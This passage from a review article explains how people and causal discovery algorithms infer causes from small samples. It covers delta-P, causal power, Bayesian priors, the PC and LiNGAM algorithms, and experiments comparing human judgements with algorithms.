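# Human priors and biases in causal judgement: how people infer causes from little data, and where they go wrong

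## Basic notions of causal learning

Causal learning, which psychologists also call causal induction, is the process by which people work out from experience what causes what. A toddler who drops a ceramic plate and a plastic one, and sees only the ceramic one break, learns from one or two such episodes that ceramic plates break more easily than plastic ones. Adults use the same ability when they decide whether coffee helps them work. People often learn such relations from a handful of cases (Lu et al., 2008).

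David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that we never observe causation directly. We observe only that one event follows another, close to it in time and place, sometimes repeatedly. But regular succession is not enough to show causation. A rooster may crow before every sunrise, and nobody believes that the crowing makes the sun rise. The psychologist Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, used that example to argue that learners must bring something of their own to what they observe. Many researchers now look for that something in the learner's *prior*, which is what the learner believes about a causal system before seeing the data, expressed as probabilities. Lu et al., for instance, propose that people expect causes to be few and strong.

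### Counting cases

Most experiments reduce the problem to one candidate cause and one effect, each either present or absent. The data then fit into a *contingency table*, which counts the cases for each of the four combinations of cause and effect. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, imagine a laboratory that injects 60 mice with a chemical, leaves another 60 uninjected, and counts how many in each group express a certain gene, meaning that the gene is active.

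| | Gene expressed | Gene not expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | 36 | 24 |
| Not injected | 30 | 30 |

*Delta-P* is the probability of the effect when the cause is present, minus its probability when the cause is absent. Here that is 36/60 − 30/60 = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The psychologists Jenkins and Ward suggested this measure in 1965, and most people would still compute it first.

Cheng objected that delta-P measures only how far two things vary together, whereas people want to know what the cause does. Half of the untreated mice express the gene without any help. If half of the injected mice would have done so too, the chemical could show its effect only in the other 30, and it worked in six of those. *Causal power*, the estimated probability that a cause, acting alone, produces its effect, allows for this:

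power = delta-P / (1 − probability of the effect without the cause) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

In a second imaginary experiment, 54 of 60 untreated mice express the gene, and all 60 injected mice do. Delta-P is again 0.1, but causal power is 1, because only six of the injected mice would be expected not to express the gene without the chemical, and all six did.

Delta-P and causal power are useful for different purposes. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) points out that someone deciding whether to pay for a treatment needs delta-P, because the benefit depends on how many extra cases the treatment brings about. The second chemical turns on the gene in every mouse that would not otherwise express it, but that is only six mice in sixty. Causal power is more useful for predicting the chemical's effect in mice that seldom express the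 gene unaided.

Causal power is sometimes undefined. Cheng once took a food allergy test in which the doctor made a grid of scratches on her back and put a different food on each. Hives came up at every spot because she was allergic to scratches. The rate of hives without any food was therefore 1, which makes the formula divide by zero. Delta-P was 0 for every food, which seems to rule them all out, but the doctor sensibly concluded that the test was inconclusive. For causes that prevent an effect, the formula is minus delta-P divided by the effect's rate without the cause, so it is undefined when the effect never occurs without the cause. A trial of a headache drug among people who have no headaches is therefore uninformative, however many people take part.

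Both measures also ignore sample size. Six mice out of ten against five out of ten would give the same 0.1 and 0.2 as the table above. Both also assume that a relation exists and estimate its strength. Whether it exists is a separate question, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum call a question of structure. They cite a delta-P of about 0.00083 for smoking and lung cancer, a very small value for a well-established link.

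### The background cause and the noisy-OR rule

Thirty mice expressed the gene without an injection, so something else must have caused it. Researchers group all the unobserved causes of the effect into a single *background cause*, which they usually treat as always present. They then need a rule for how the background and candidate causes combine.

The usual choice is the *noisy-OR* rule. Each cause gets its own independent chance to produce the effect, and the effect fails to occur only if every cause fails. Call the strength of the background cause w0 and that of the candidate w1. With both present, the probability of the effect is

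1 − (1 − w0)(1 − w1)

For the mice, w0 is 0.5 and w1 is 0.2. The background fails to produce the effect with probability 0.5 and the chemical fails with probability 0.8, so both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The probability of the effect is therefore 0.6, which matches the rate among the injected mice. If both strengths were 1, the rule would become the logical "or", hence the name.

Causal power follows from the noisy-OR rule. The candidate raises the probability of the effect from w0 to w0 + w1 − w0w1, so delta-P equals w1(1 − w0), and dividing by 1 − w0 gives w1. *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* (Glymour, 1998) showed in this way that Cheng's theory implicitly assumes a noisy-OR. Delta-P is the matching estimate under a different rule, in which the strengths of causes add. Addition can give impossible probabilities, since a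 background of 0.9 and a candidate of 0.2 would together produce the effect with probability 1.1. But noisy-OR is also an assumption about how causes work, and it does not suit every case. A lit cigarette and a dry forest start a fire jointly, and neither is likely to start one alone. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suspect that the right rule depends on what a person believes about the mechanism.

The estimate also requires the background cause to be equally common whether the candidate is present or absent. Ambuehl and colleagues mention a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign for holiday sales that might have come anyway. The holiday season is part of the background and coincides with the advertising, so a contingency table can show a large delta-P even if the campaign did nothing.

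### Causal graphs, observing and intervening

A *causal graph* represents such relationships as variables joined by arrows, each running from a direct cause to its effect. The firm's graph would have one arrow from the season to advertising, another from the season to sales, and possibly a third from advertising to sales. An arrow means that changing the first variable from outside may change the second even if all the others are held fixed. The graph does not specify how strong the influence is or what form it takes. The arrows cannot form a loop, so when two variables affect each other, as income and spending do, researchers give each period its own variables. This year's income then affects next year's spending, which affects income the year after.

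An *intervention* sets a variable from outside rather than just observing it. Interest rates and prices often rise together, and a voter who notices this may blame the central bank for the inflation it is trying to fight. High rates are good evidence of high inflation, but it doesn't follow that forcing rates up would cause inflation. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's standard notation, P(inflation | high rates) is the probability of inflation when we observe high rates, and P(inflation | do(high rates)) is the probability when we force rates up. To work out the second, we delete every arrow that points into the controlled variable and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. Rates set from outside no longer respond to prices, so they are no longer evidence of what prices were doing.

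Economists look for natural events that do the same job. The draft lottery in the United States, which Joshua Angrist used in 1990 to estimate the effects of military service, cut the link between serving and the things that normally lead people to serve, such as social background. The toddler with the plates runs a cruder version of this experiment. In Cheng's analysis, manipulating the candidate cause oneself helps so much because it is the best way to make the other causes equally common with it and without it. This works only to the extent that the person's choices do not depend on those other causes. For example, a doctor who gives a new drug to the healthiest patients learns little from the intervention.

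### What a correlation leaves open

If X and Y tend to occur together and nobody has intervened, X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or some third thing may cause both. The voter concluded that X causes Y when in fact Y causes X, and the firm may have drawn the same conclusion when a third thing causes both.

More data of the same kind will not settle the matter. Of the 120 mice, 36 were both injected and expressing the gene, a share of 0.3. If injection affects the gene, that share is the proportion injected times the proportion of injected mice that express the gene: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the gene affects injection, it is the proportion expressing the gene (66 of 120) times the proportion of those that were injected (36 of 66): 0.55 × 0.545 ≈ 0.3. The other three cells of the table work out the same way, so the counts also fit the absurd idea that an active gene attracts injections. They fit a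 common cause too. For example, the laboratory may have taken all its injected mice from one litter, in which the gene is active 60 percent of the time regardless of injection. We can rule out these explanations only by knowing how the experimenters chose the mice.

Observing a third variable helps in some cases. Ambuehl and colleagues discuss a graph in which jogging causes both fitness and weight loss. This shape, one cause with two effects, is a *fork*. Compare it with a *chain*, in which fitness leads people to jog and jogging makes them lose weight. Under either graph, fitness and weight loss go together in the population at large. Under either graph, the link vanishes among people who jog equally much, because jogging carries all of it. The algebra confirms that nothing else differs. The chain gives the probability of any combination as

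P(fitness) × P(jogging | fitness) × P(weight loss | jogging)

and the fork gives it as

P(jogging) × P(fitness | jogging) × P(weight loss | jogging)

The first two factors in each line multiply to the joint probability of fitness and jogging, so the full products are equal. Graphs that allow exactly the same patterns in observed data are *Markov equivalent*, and observing even a million joggers would not distinguish these two. An intervention, such as making sedentary people jog, would, because the fork predicts that these people will become fitter and the chain predicts no change in their fitness.

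In a third structure, the *collider*, two causes point to one effect. Suppose a university admits students either for their ability or for their parents' donations, and that ability and wealth are unrelated in the population. Among admitted students they become related, since a student with poor parents must have got in on ability. In chains and forks, by contrast, the two outer variables are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of the middle variable. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same connections, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and the same colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Observation alone can therefore distinguish a collider from a chain or a fork, but not a chain from a fork. People still form firm views about such cases, so they must be using something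 besides the correlations, such as the order of events or their priors.

### Bayes' rule

The rule for combining a prior with data comes from Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / [the sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′]

P(h), the *prior*, is how plausible the hypothesis was before the learner saw the data. P(d | h), the *likelihood*, is the probability of seeing these data if the hypothesis were true. P(h | d), the *posterior*, is the learner's belief in the hypothesis afterwards. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and the denominator only makes the beliefs add up to 1. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the rule with grey clouds on a summer day. A forest fire would explain them about as well as coming rain, but fires are much rarer, so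 rain is the better guess.

The same reasoning applies to real causal data. James Currie, an eighteenth-century ship's surgeon who later practised in Liverpool, described an outbreak of fever in which sixteen people fell ill and two died. He doused seven of the sixteen with cold water, and all seven recovered. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, that the water does nothing or that it always saves the patient. If the other nine went without it, seven of them recovered, which gives a recovery rate without treatment of about 7/9. The chance of seven recoveries in a row is then about 0.17 if the water does nothing, and 1 if it always works. A learner who thought the two hypotheses equally likely at the start should now be 85 percent sure that it always works. A learner who started out giving the cure a one-in-ten chance should be only 39 percent sure. Encouraged by the result, Currie went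 on to treat hundreds of patients.

Comparing two hypotheses is simple, but a serious model has to consider every possible causal strength. *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships* (Yeung and Griffiths, 2015) describes the usual method for a cause that promotes its effect. The method applies Bayes' rule to all pairs of values for w0 and w1, with likelihoods given by the noisy-OR rule, and estimates the candidate's strength as the average of w1 under the posterior. A calculation like this, which makes perfect use of the data and the stated assumptions, is called an *ideal learner*, and researchers compare people's judgements with it. Its estimates depend on the prior, so a person whose judgements look poor compared with one ideal learner may agree closely with another.

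### Three meanings of "bias"

Researchers use "bias" to mean a prior, a computational shortcut or a systematic error, and much confusion about human rationality comes from mixing up these meanings.

In machine learning and much of cognitive science, an *inductive bias* is anything other than the data that leads a learner to favour one hypothesis over another. In Bayes' rule, the prior plays this role. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives the example of a shaded disc on a page, which could be a bump, a dent or flat ink, since all three fit the light that reaches the eye. People see a bump or a dent, depending on the shading, because human vision works as if light came from above. That assumption is nearly always right outdoors, but here it misleads people because the disc is flat. Without some such assumption, though, nobody could settle on an interpretation.

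Exact inference over many hypotheses takes more time and memory than people have, so they must approximate. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) treats human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. Probability matching may fit this account. People who should be 70 percent confident in an answer tend to give it about 70 percent of the time, although they would be right more often if they always gave it. They would behave this way if they drew one or a few hypotheses at random, in proportion to their plausibility, instead of weighing every hypothesis.

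A systematic error is a departure from ideal inference that goes in the same direction across people or cases. This is the closest to the everyday sense of "bias", and the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a similar definition, which Johnson discusses alongside a neutral one. The forum essay *Inductive Bias* separates this kind of error from a prior by defining statistical bias as "a systematic direction in errors" and inductive bias as "a systematic direction in belief revisions". A prior that matches the world speeds up learning, but one that doesn't can be worse than having no prior.

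So we cannot tell from an error alone what caused it. Suppose that people shown Currie's seven patients were, on average, 95 percent sure of the cure. They may have started out with more faith in cold water than either of the two learners above, and then reasoned perfectly. Or they may have started at even odds and skipped a step in their reasoning, for instance by not considering how many patients would have recovered anyway. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to measure the prior separately.

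## Why a small sample needs prior assumptions

Suppose someone eats prawns on two evenings and gets hives both times, then eats none on two other evenings and gets no hives. Most people would suspect the prawns, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small contingency tables, gives weaker grounds for suspicion. It calculates how often chance alone would produce a match this good if prawns and hives were unrelated. There are six ways to pick the two evenings with hives from the four, and only one picks both prawn evenings, so the probability is 1/6 (one-sided, counting only matches in which prawns go with hives). Scientists usually want 1/20 or less, but 1/6 is the lowest value possible with four evenings. Six evenings, three with prawns and three without, would give exactly 1/20 if hives again occurred only on the prawn evenings and on all of them.

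Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses. Under "strong link", hives follow on 90 percent of evenings with prawns and 10 percent of evenings without. Under "no link", they come on half of all evenings. The outcome of each of the four evenings had a probability of 0.9 under the strong link and 0.5 under no link, so each evening multiplies the odds of a strong link by 1.8, and all four multiply them by about 10.5. A learner who began at even odds is now 91 percent sure of the link.

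Much of that confidence comes from the hypotheses the learner left out. Another learner might think that prawn evenings and other evenings either share one rate of hives or have two separate rates, and treat every value of each rate as equally likely. The average probability of the data is then 1/9 with separate rates and 1/30 with a shared rate, so the same four evenings favour a link by only 3.3 to 1.

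The two-hypothesis learner does badly if the true rates are 0.6 with prawns and 0.4 without. Each evening has a 0.6 chance of fitting the strong-link pattern, which would raise the log odds of a strong link by ln 1.8 = 0.59, and a 0.4 chance of going against it, which would lower them by ln 5 = 1.61. The log odds therefore fall by an average of 0.4 × 1.61 − 0.6 × 0.59, or about 0.29 nats per evening (a nat is the unit of evidence when we use natural logarithms). After 20 evenings the odds are typically more than 300 to 1 against the strong link, and the learner is wrongly almost certain that prawns do nothing. With 200 evenings, half of them with prawns, an ordinary significance test would detect the link about four times in five, but the learner would typically be even more certain that there is no link. This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses it is given, and "no link"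 is closer to the truth than the strong link. The same happens with any link weaker than about 0.73 with prawns and 0.27 without.

### Testing for independence

Causal discovery algorithms infer causal graphs from data. Most assume far less about the strength of causes than the prawn eater does, and they need far more data.

The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991, relies on tests of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent if they are unrelated among cases that share the value of some third variable. PC first draws a line between every pair of variables. It then removes the line between any two variables that a test finds independent, first across all cases, then among cases matched on one other variable, then on two, and so on. In the jogging example, PC removes the line between fitness and weight loss, because they are unrelated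 among people who jog the same amount, and records that jogging separated them.

PC then adds arrows. It finds pairs of variables that have no line between them but are both joined to a third. If the third variable was not what separated the pair, it must be a collider, and PC points both arrows at it. For example, PC would point arrows from ability and parental wealth to university admission. Further rules add an arrow wherever the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider. The two lines from jogging get no arrows, because the chain and the fork fit the data equally well.

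*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) lists four assumptions behind this procedure. The *Markov condition* is that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its effects. *Faithfulness* rules out independence by coincidence. Suppose jogging burns fat but also makes people hungry, and the two influences on weight cancel exactly. The data would show no relation between jogging and weight, and PC would wrongly delete the arrow between them. *Causal sufficiency* means that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. The fourth assumption is that the independence tests give the right answers.

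Small samples break the last of these. To compare people who match on five yes-or-no variables, PC has to split them into 32 groups. A study of 100 people leaves about three in each, fewer than the prawn eater's four evenings. The loss is smaller with continuous measurements and straight-line relations, where each matching variable reduces the effective sample by roughly one case. But 20 cases matched on ten variables still give only about as much information as ten unmatched ones. When a test misses a dependence, PC removes a true line, and as Averin and colleagues explain, the mistake can also misdirect arrows elsewhere in the graph. According to the review *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), Colombo and Maathuis showed in 2014 that with limited data even the order in which the variables are listed can change the result.

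The number of tests grows too. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) proves that, for any constraint-based algorithm, this number rises exponentially with the size of the largest group of variables that are all directly connected to one another. Each extra test adds another chance of error.

With continuous variables, even a large sample needs prior assumptions. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that if a test of conditional independence limits false alarms for every continuous distribution, it has no power to detect any dependence, whatever the sample size. A useful test must assume something about the form of the relation, for instance that it is linear with normally distributed noise.

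### Scoring whole graphs

Other algorithms give each candidate graph a score and search for the best one. The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion, which is the log probability of the data under the graph's best-fitting strengths, minus half the logarithm of the number of cases for each free parameter. The subtraction keeps a graph from scoring higher just because it has more arrows.

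A graph with a link fits the prawn eater's four evenings perfectly, so their log probability is 0. Without a link, each evening has a probability of 0.5, which gives a total of −2.77. BIC subtracts half of ln 4, or 0.69, for the link's extra parameter, so the graph with the link still scores 2.08 higher. This is weak evidence, because if hives came on evenings chosen by coin toss, BIC would still connect them with prawns, or with the absence of prawns, in 10 of the 16 possible outcomes. The penalty rests on an approximation that holds only for large samples. With 1,000 cases, BIC makes this mistake less than 1 percent of the time.

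The other difficulty is the number of causal graphs to search. Three variables allow 25 graphs, five allow 29,281 and ten allow about 4.2 × 10^18. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) puts the limit of exhaustive search at about 30 variables. Greedy equivalence search, the classic shortcut, repeatedly adds the connection that most improves the graph's score until no addition helps, then deletes connections in the same way. It can stop at a graph that no single change improves, even though a better one exists.

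Better search does not help when the score favors a wrong graph. *Embracing Discrete Search* (2025) tested dense graphs of 25 variables, each directly connected to 16 others on average. About 50,000 cases were enough to identify the right graph, up to Markov equivalence. With 1,000 cases, the best algorithms consistently found wrong graphs that scored higher than the true one. In a dense graph, each cause adds little once the others are known, so its separate effect is hard to detect.

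BIC is consistent, meaning that with enough data it picks the right graph for any fixed causal system that meets its assumptions. But Robins and colleagues proved in 2003 that if we assume only faithfulness, no single sample size works for every system. However many cases we collect, there are systems whose influences so nearly cancel that the algorithm will probably get them wrong. The usual fix, which Kugler and colleagues discuss, is to assume that every real dependence exceeds some minimum strength. This assumption is hard to justify in general, because the share of systems that violate it can be large and grows quickly with the number of variables and connections.

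Strength matters more than the number of variables in simpler graphs as well. *Optimal structure learning and conditional independence testing* (2025) studies graphs that contain no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows. The smallest adequate sample is proportional to

log d / c^α

where d is the number of variables, c is the strength of the weakest links, and α depends on the type of data. If α is 2, halving the strength quadruples the sample needed, while going from 1,000 variables to 2,000 adds only 10 percent. A world of few and strong causes is therefore exactly the world in which a small sample goes furthest, and that is the world psychologists think people expect.

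### Using the shape of the noise

Unlike the two approaches described so far, LiNGAM, the "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model", can tell a chain from a fork. It assumes that each effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the noise does not follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

For example, let the cause be the number on one die, and let the effect be that number plus the roll of a second die. Subtracting the cause from the effect leaves the second roll, which varies in the same way whatever the first die showed. In the other direction, the best prediction of the first die is half the total. When the total is 12, both dice must show six, so the prediction is exactly right. When the total is 7, it can be off by as much as 2.5. The size of the error depends on the total, so the total cannot be the cause. If both rolls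 came from normal distributions instead, the errors would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and we could not use them to tell cause from effect.

The clue is also faint in small samples. A total of 12 comes up on average once in 36 throws, so ten throws will usually not include one. The closer the noise is to normal, the fainter the clue. Kugler and colleagues know of no theory that gives the sample size needed for a given departure from normality. They simulated systems of 50 variables and 1,000 cases and found that DirectLiNGAM, a common version of the method, fails as the noise approaches normal. The method also uses regression residuals, the errors left after prediction. According to *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026), residual-based statistics become unreliable when cases are few, especially with many variables.

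DirectLiNGAM does well when its assumptions hold and data are plentiful. In *CausalProfiler* (2025), it outperformed PC and greedy equivalence search on systems of 10 to 20 variables with linear relations, evenly spread noise and 1,000 cases. But in another simulation by Kugler and colleagues, a score-based method beat DirectLiNGAM even though DirectLiNGAM's assumptions were met, because the random graphs happened to contain so many colliders that few directions were left to guess. DirectLiNGAM won on chains without colliders, where the score-based method had to guess every direction.

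### Granger's method for time series

The economist Clive Granger proposed a test for variables recorded repeatedly over time. The test predicts the current value of one series from its own past, then checks whether adding the past of a second series improves the prediction. If it does, the second series "Granger-causes" the first. The method infers the direction from time order because it assumes that causes precede their effects. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data*, call this assumption temporal priority and count it among the field's untestable foundations.

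One thing can predict another without causing it. A falling barometer improves storm forecasts, so it passes Granger's test for causation unless the analysis also includes air pressure. Infrequent records can also hide the order of events. If sales respond to an advertisement within a day but a firm records both monthly, the cause and effect appear simultaneous.

So much data is needed because the equations include many past values. With ten series and five past values of each, every prediction equation has 50 coefficients, and eight years of monthly records provide only about two observations per coefficient. Analysts can include fewer past values by assuming that effects follow quickly, but that is another prior assumption, about delay.

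### Sample sizes and accuracy in practice

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on 100 artificial systems of 30 variables, varying only the number of cases. Each method's F1 score combines the share of its arrows that are right with the share of true arrows it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The control was a method that orders the variables at random and predicts each from those before it. GIES is a version of greedy equivalence search that can also use interventions, although it had none here. FoundCause is a neural network trained beforehand on many causal systems, so it starts with a learned prior.

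| Method | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| PC | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| LiNGAM | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| GIES | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| FoundCause | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

With 100 cases, PC did no better than the control. Most methods that improved did so before 1,000 cases and had levelled off by 2,000. LiNGAM's results hardly changed with more data, probably because many of the systems had curved or irregular relations that violate its assumptions. FoundCause, which uses a learned prior, did better with 100 cases than PC did with 10,000. Its advantage disappeared on 13 real datasets, where it scored 0.21 and the control 0.20, although the "true" graphs for those datasets are partly expert opinion.

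Data whose variables have many possible values need larger samples still. In *Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian Network structure learning algorithms with noisy data*, Constantinou, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested 15 algorithms on six networks of 8 to 109 variables, with 100 to 1,000,000 cases. Accuracy usually peaked at 100,000 cases or more. The number of variables was a poor guide to difficulty. An eight-variable medical network needed 18 parameters, while a nine-variable football network needed 1,049 because each of its variables had five to eight possible values. Score-based algorithms generally beat those that test independence. After adding the flaws of real data, such as missing values, wrong entries and hidden variables, the researchers concluded that tests on clean artificial data may overstate real performance by 10 to more than 50 percent.

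### The argument from scarce data

People seem to manage with much less. Ambuehl and colleagues describe how humans learn so much from so little as one of the enduring puzzles of cognitive science. The usual explanation is an argument that we can set out in four steps:

1. People are often right about causes after seeing a handful of cases.
2. A handful of cases does not settle the matter without assumptions.
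3. So people bring assumptions to the cases.
4. Since people are often right, these assumptions roughly fit the world.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum's *Theory-Based Causal Induction* (2009) develops the argument most fully. It opens with Edmond Halley, who noticed in 1695 that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths about 76 years apart. He concluded that they were one comet and predicted its return in 1758. Three sightings were enough because Newton's physics had already restricted the possible orbits. Griffiths and Tenenbaum see everyday learning the same way, with people needing fewer cases the more they already know about how something works. People who know little beyond the counts in a contingency table need tens of cases, while people who understand something of a simple machine need a handful. One collision between two objects is enough, because people already have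 detailed expectations about how objects move when they touch.

Part of this knowledge is about which causes are plausible. Thomas Shultz showed in 1982 that young children expect a lamp rather than a fan to produce a spot of light, and a fan rather than a tuning fork to blow out a candle. A child who rules out the fan as the source of the light before seeing any data has one fewer hypothesis to test.

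Step 1 needs care because people's successes are easier to notice than their mistakes. Griffiths and Tenenbaum acknowledge that people also miss real causes and see causes that do not exist. How often people are right depends on the task, and experiments that compare people with algorithms measure this better than anecdotes do.

Step 2 is true of samples of any size. Shah and Peters' theorem applies to a million cases as well as to four, and PC cannot draw a single arrow without its four assumptions. Everyone who infers a cause therefore brings assumptions, so step 3, read literally, does not distinguish people from algorithms. The interesting claim is that people make stronger assumptions than the standard algorithms do about how powerful causes are, which causes are plausible and how soon effects follow. The fact that people infer causes from scarce data supports this claim only if we can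 rule out simpler explanations. One is that people accept weaker evidence. Fisher's test is strict by convention because scientists want to avoid false discoveries, whereas someone who gives up prawns after four evenings loses very little if the suspicion is wrong. People might suspect the prawns without any particular belief about causal strength, and merely act sooner.

The comparison with algorithms is also unfair if people have information that the algorithms lack. Kugler and colleagues point out that researchers often know the order in which things happened, and suggest that posing the problem without it may be artificial. A known order fixes the direction of every possible arrow, so each of the 45 pairs among ten variables either has an arrow or doesn't. This reduces the number of possible graphs from 4.2 × 10^18 to about 3.5 × 10^13. PC software already lets users forbid or require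 particular arrows, and an algorithm given the same knowledge as a person might do just as well with the same data. This objection supports steps 3 and 4, because it accepts that learning from little data depends on prior assumptions. It counts against the idea that people have some better method of learning.

However, giving an algorithm a prior assumption is not always enough. In *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference* (2026), novices applied four algorithms to data from a heart-drug trial to choose which variables to adjust for when estimating how taking a placebo regularly affects survival. The true effect was almost certainly zero. Supplying a time order made the graphs easier to interpret, but only about half of the analyses gave results compatible with zero. In the more complex analyses, the experts' own choice of variables left less error. Experts know more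 than the order of events, and much of what they know is hard to express as a list of arrows that the graph must not contain.

A second objection, to step 2, is that the cases in a contingency table may be only a small part of what people are given, so they might not need a prior. An experimenter who asks whether a chemical makes a plant bloom has already identified the candidate cause, implied that the other conditions are equal, and often shown the events in order. A toddler with two plates chooses which one to drop and sees it break at once. Such information can rule out some explanations. If the prawn eater had tossed a coin each evening to decide what to eat, hives could not have influenced the choice of food, and no common cause could have influenced both. But the coin toss would not rule out coincidence. Fisher's test would still give 1/6, and anyone who is 91 percent sure must still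 have assumed something about the strength of the link or about how likely prawns were to cause hives in the first place. Experimenters can test whether people rely on such assumptions by keeping the instructions and the cases identical and varying only what people learned beforehand.

The third objection concerns step 4. Experimenters choose the causes in their tasks, and they often choose a few reliable ones, partly because a session lasts less than an hour. A learner who expects strong links will do well there, just as the two-hypothesis learner does when the true rates are 0.9 and 0.1, but this would show only that the prior fits the laboratory. Algorithm research has the same problem, and Kugler and colleagues conjecture that no set of test problems can be neutral, because any restriction on the problems favours some methods over others. Outside the laboratory, some important causes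 are weak in absolute terms. Smoking raises the probability of lung cancer by so little on this measure that a learner who considered only strong links would dismiss it.

Laboratory tasks cannot show whether people's assumptions fit the world, because that depends on how strong and how numerous causes are in ordinary life. Experimenters can, however, test whether people rely on an expectation of strong links by including weak causes. If they do, they should make the prawn eater's mistake when the true rates are 0.6 and 0.4, and become more confident that there is no link as they see more cases.

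## How people's accuracy compares with that of algorithms

A few experiments have given people and causal discovery algorithms the same data. People did as well as the algorithms in some and far worse in others, and the result often depended on what the researchers counted as a right answer. The argument from scarce data starts from the claim that people are often right about causes after a handful of cases, which could suggest that they match or beat the algorithms. Griffiths and Tenenbaum write that people infer causal relations from samples too small for any statistical test to give a significant result, and that people solve problems, such as working out hidden causes, that were still hard for statistical methods in 2009.

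### Three yardsticks

Researchers can score a person's answer against the *true graph* (the causal graph that generated the data), the output of an algorithm, or the ideal learner. The same answer can score well against one and badly against another.

Suppose a computer generates 1,000 patients from a graph in which disease B causes disease C. Someone sees from the records that the diseases tend to occur together and is 50 percent sure of each direction. This answer is half wrong when scored against the true graph, but it matches the answer of an ideal learner with no prior reason to favour either direction, because the two graphs are Markov equivalent. It would also match the output of the PC algorithm, which would draw a line between the diseases without an arrow. With only ten patients, PC would usually draw no line at all, and a person who gave the same answer would be wrong.

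People may match an algorithm only because both are doing badly. Comparing people with an ideal learner is a better test of their reasoning, although it is fair only to people who share the learner's prior. The argument from scarce data depends on people reaching correct beliefs, so it should be tested by comparing their answers with the true graph. Scores on that comparison mean little without the score for guessing, since 45 percent is poor with two options and good with five.

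### Medical students and a thousand patients

Hashem and Cooper (1996), in *Human Causal Discovery from Observational Data*, gave 20 medical students nine sets of 1,000 imaginary patients. A computer had generated each set from a causal graph of two or three yes-or-no variables. The students could look up how common any variable was among patients with any combination of the others. The instructions ruled out causal loops and hidden variables. In each set, two of the variables were diseases, B and C, and the students divided 100 points among three answers: B causes C, C causes B, or neither directly causes the other.

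Hashem and Cooper compared the students' answers with those of an algorithm that initially gave every possible graph equal probability and then updated the probabilities with Bayes' rule. With at most three variables, it could check every graph, so it was an ideal learner given that prior. The students' answers differed significantly from the algorithm's on seven of the nine sets, and Hashem and Cooper judged the students poor except at recognising that two diseases were unrelated. In most sets that had a link, the first disease raised the probability of the second from 25 to 75 percent, so the association was easy to notice, but the students could not find its direction.

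In two of the sets, one well-chosen query would have nearly settled whether B causes C or C causes B, because the third variable was gender, which no disease can cause. Suppose B affects 75 percent of one sex and 25 percent of the other. If B causes C, then C must also differ between the sexes, at 62.5 percent against 37.5, whereas if C causes B, then C is equally common in both. An ideal learner would also check that the difference in C disappears among patients who have B, to rule out a direct effect of gender on C. When Hashem and Cooper asked the students at the end to define causality, almost all of the answers mentioned only two variables. The researchers concluded that the students had judged B and C without looking at anything else.

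On the three-variable sets with a real relation, most answers were slightly further from the algorithm's than random guesses would have been. This is not as bad as it sounds, because the students and Hashem and Cooper's random guesser answered under different rules. The random guesser picks any number from 0 to 100 with equal probability, so where the right answer is 100 it misses by 50 points on average. The students had to divide 100 points among three answers. A student with no idea would give 33 to each and miss by 67, while one who saw the association and split the points evenly between the two directions would miss by 50. The students' scores are what we would expect from people who could not tell the direction and divided their points accordingly.

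On one set, the students' answers did not differ significantly from the algorithm's. Hashem and Cooper traced this to an unlucky sample that led the algorithm to a poor answer. The algorithm did better with other or larger samples.

### Learning by watching

*The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) used stories such as a rocket launch that depends on pressure, which depends on temperature. The true graph was a chain with unreliable links. After watching 50 trials, people chose among five graphs, and Ambuehl and colleagues report that the participants did no better than chance. Part of the shortfall may come from the task, because a fork with pressure in the middle would fit the observations exactly as well as the chain. If the options include both, even an ideal learner has to guess between them.

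White (2006) reports five experiments in *How well is causal structure inferred from cooccurrence information?*. Participants read sentences about which populations in a nature reserve occurred together and tried to work out the causal links in two systems of five populations each. Few succeeded, even though causes always produced their effects, there were no indirect effects, and White explained to some participants how to infer causes from such patterns. Nobody worked out both systems without the explanation. Participants relied more on the order of events, although White had given them no advice about using it.

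*Show and tell* (Nam, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) compared learning causes by watching with learning them by being told. The 156 participants tried to work out how three lights on a device activated one another. One group saw only which lights came on. Another read a true statement from a robot each time, such as "B activated because A activated". A third group had both. For each pair of lights, participants drew an arrow one way, drew it the other way, or drew none, so guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

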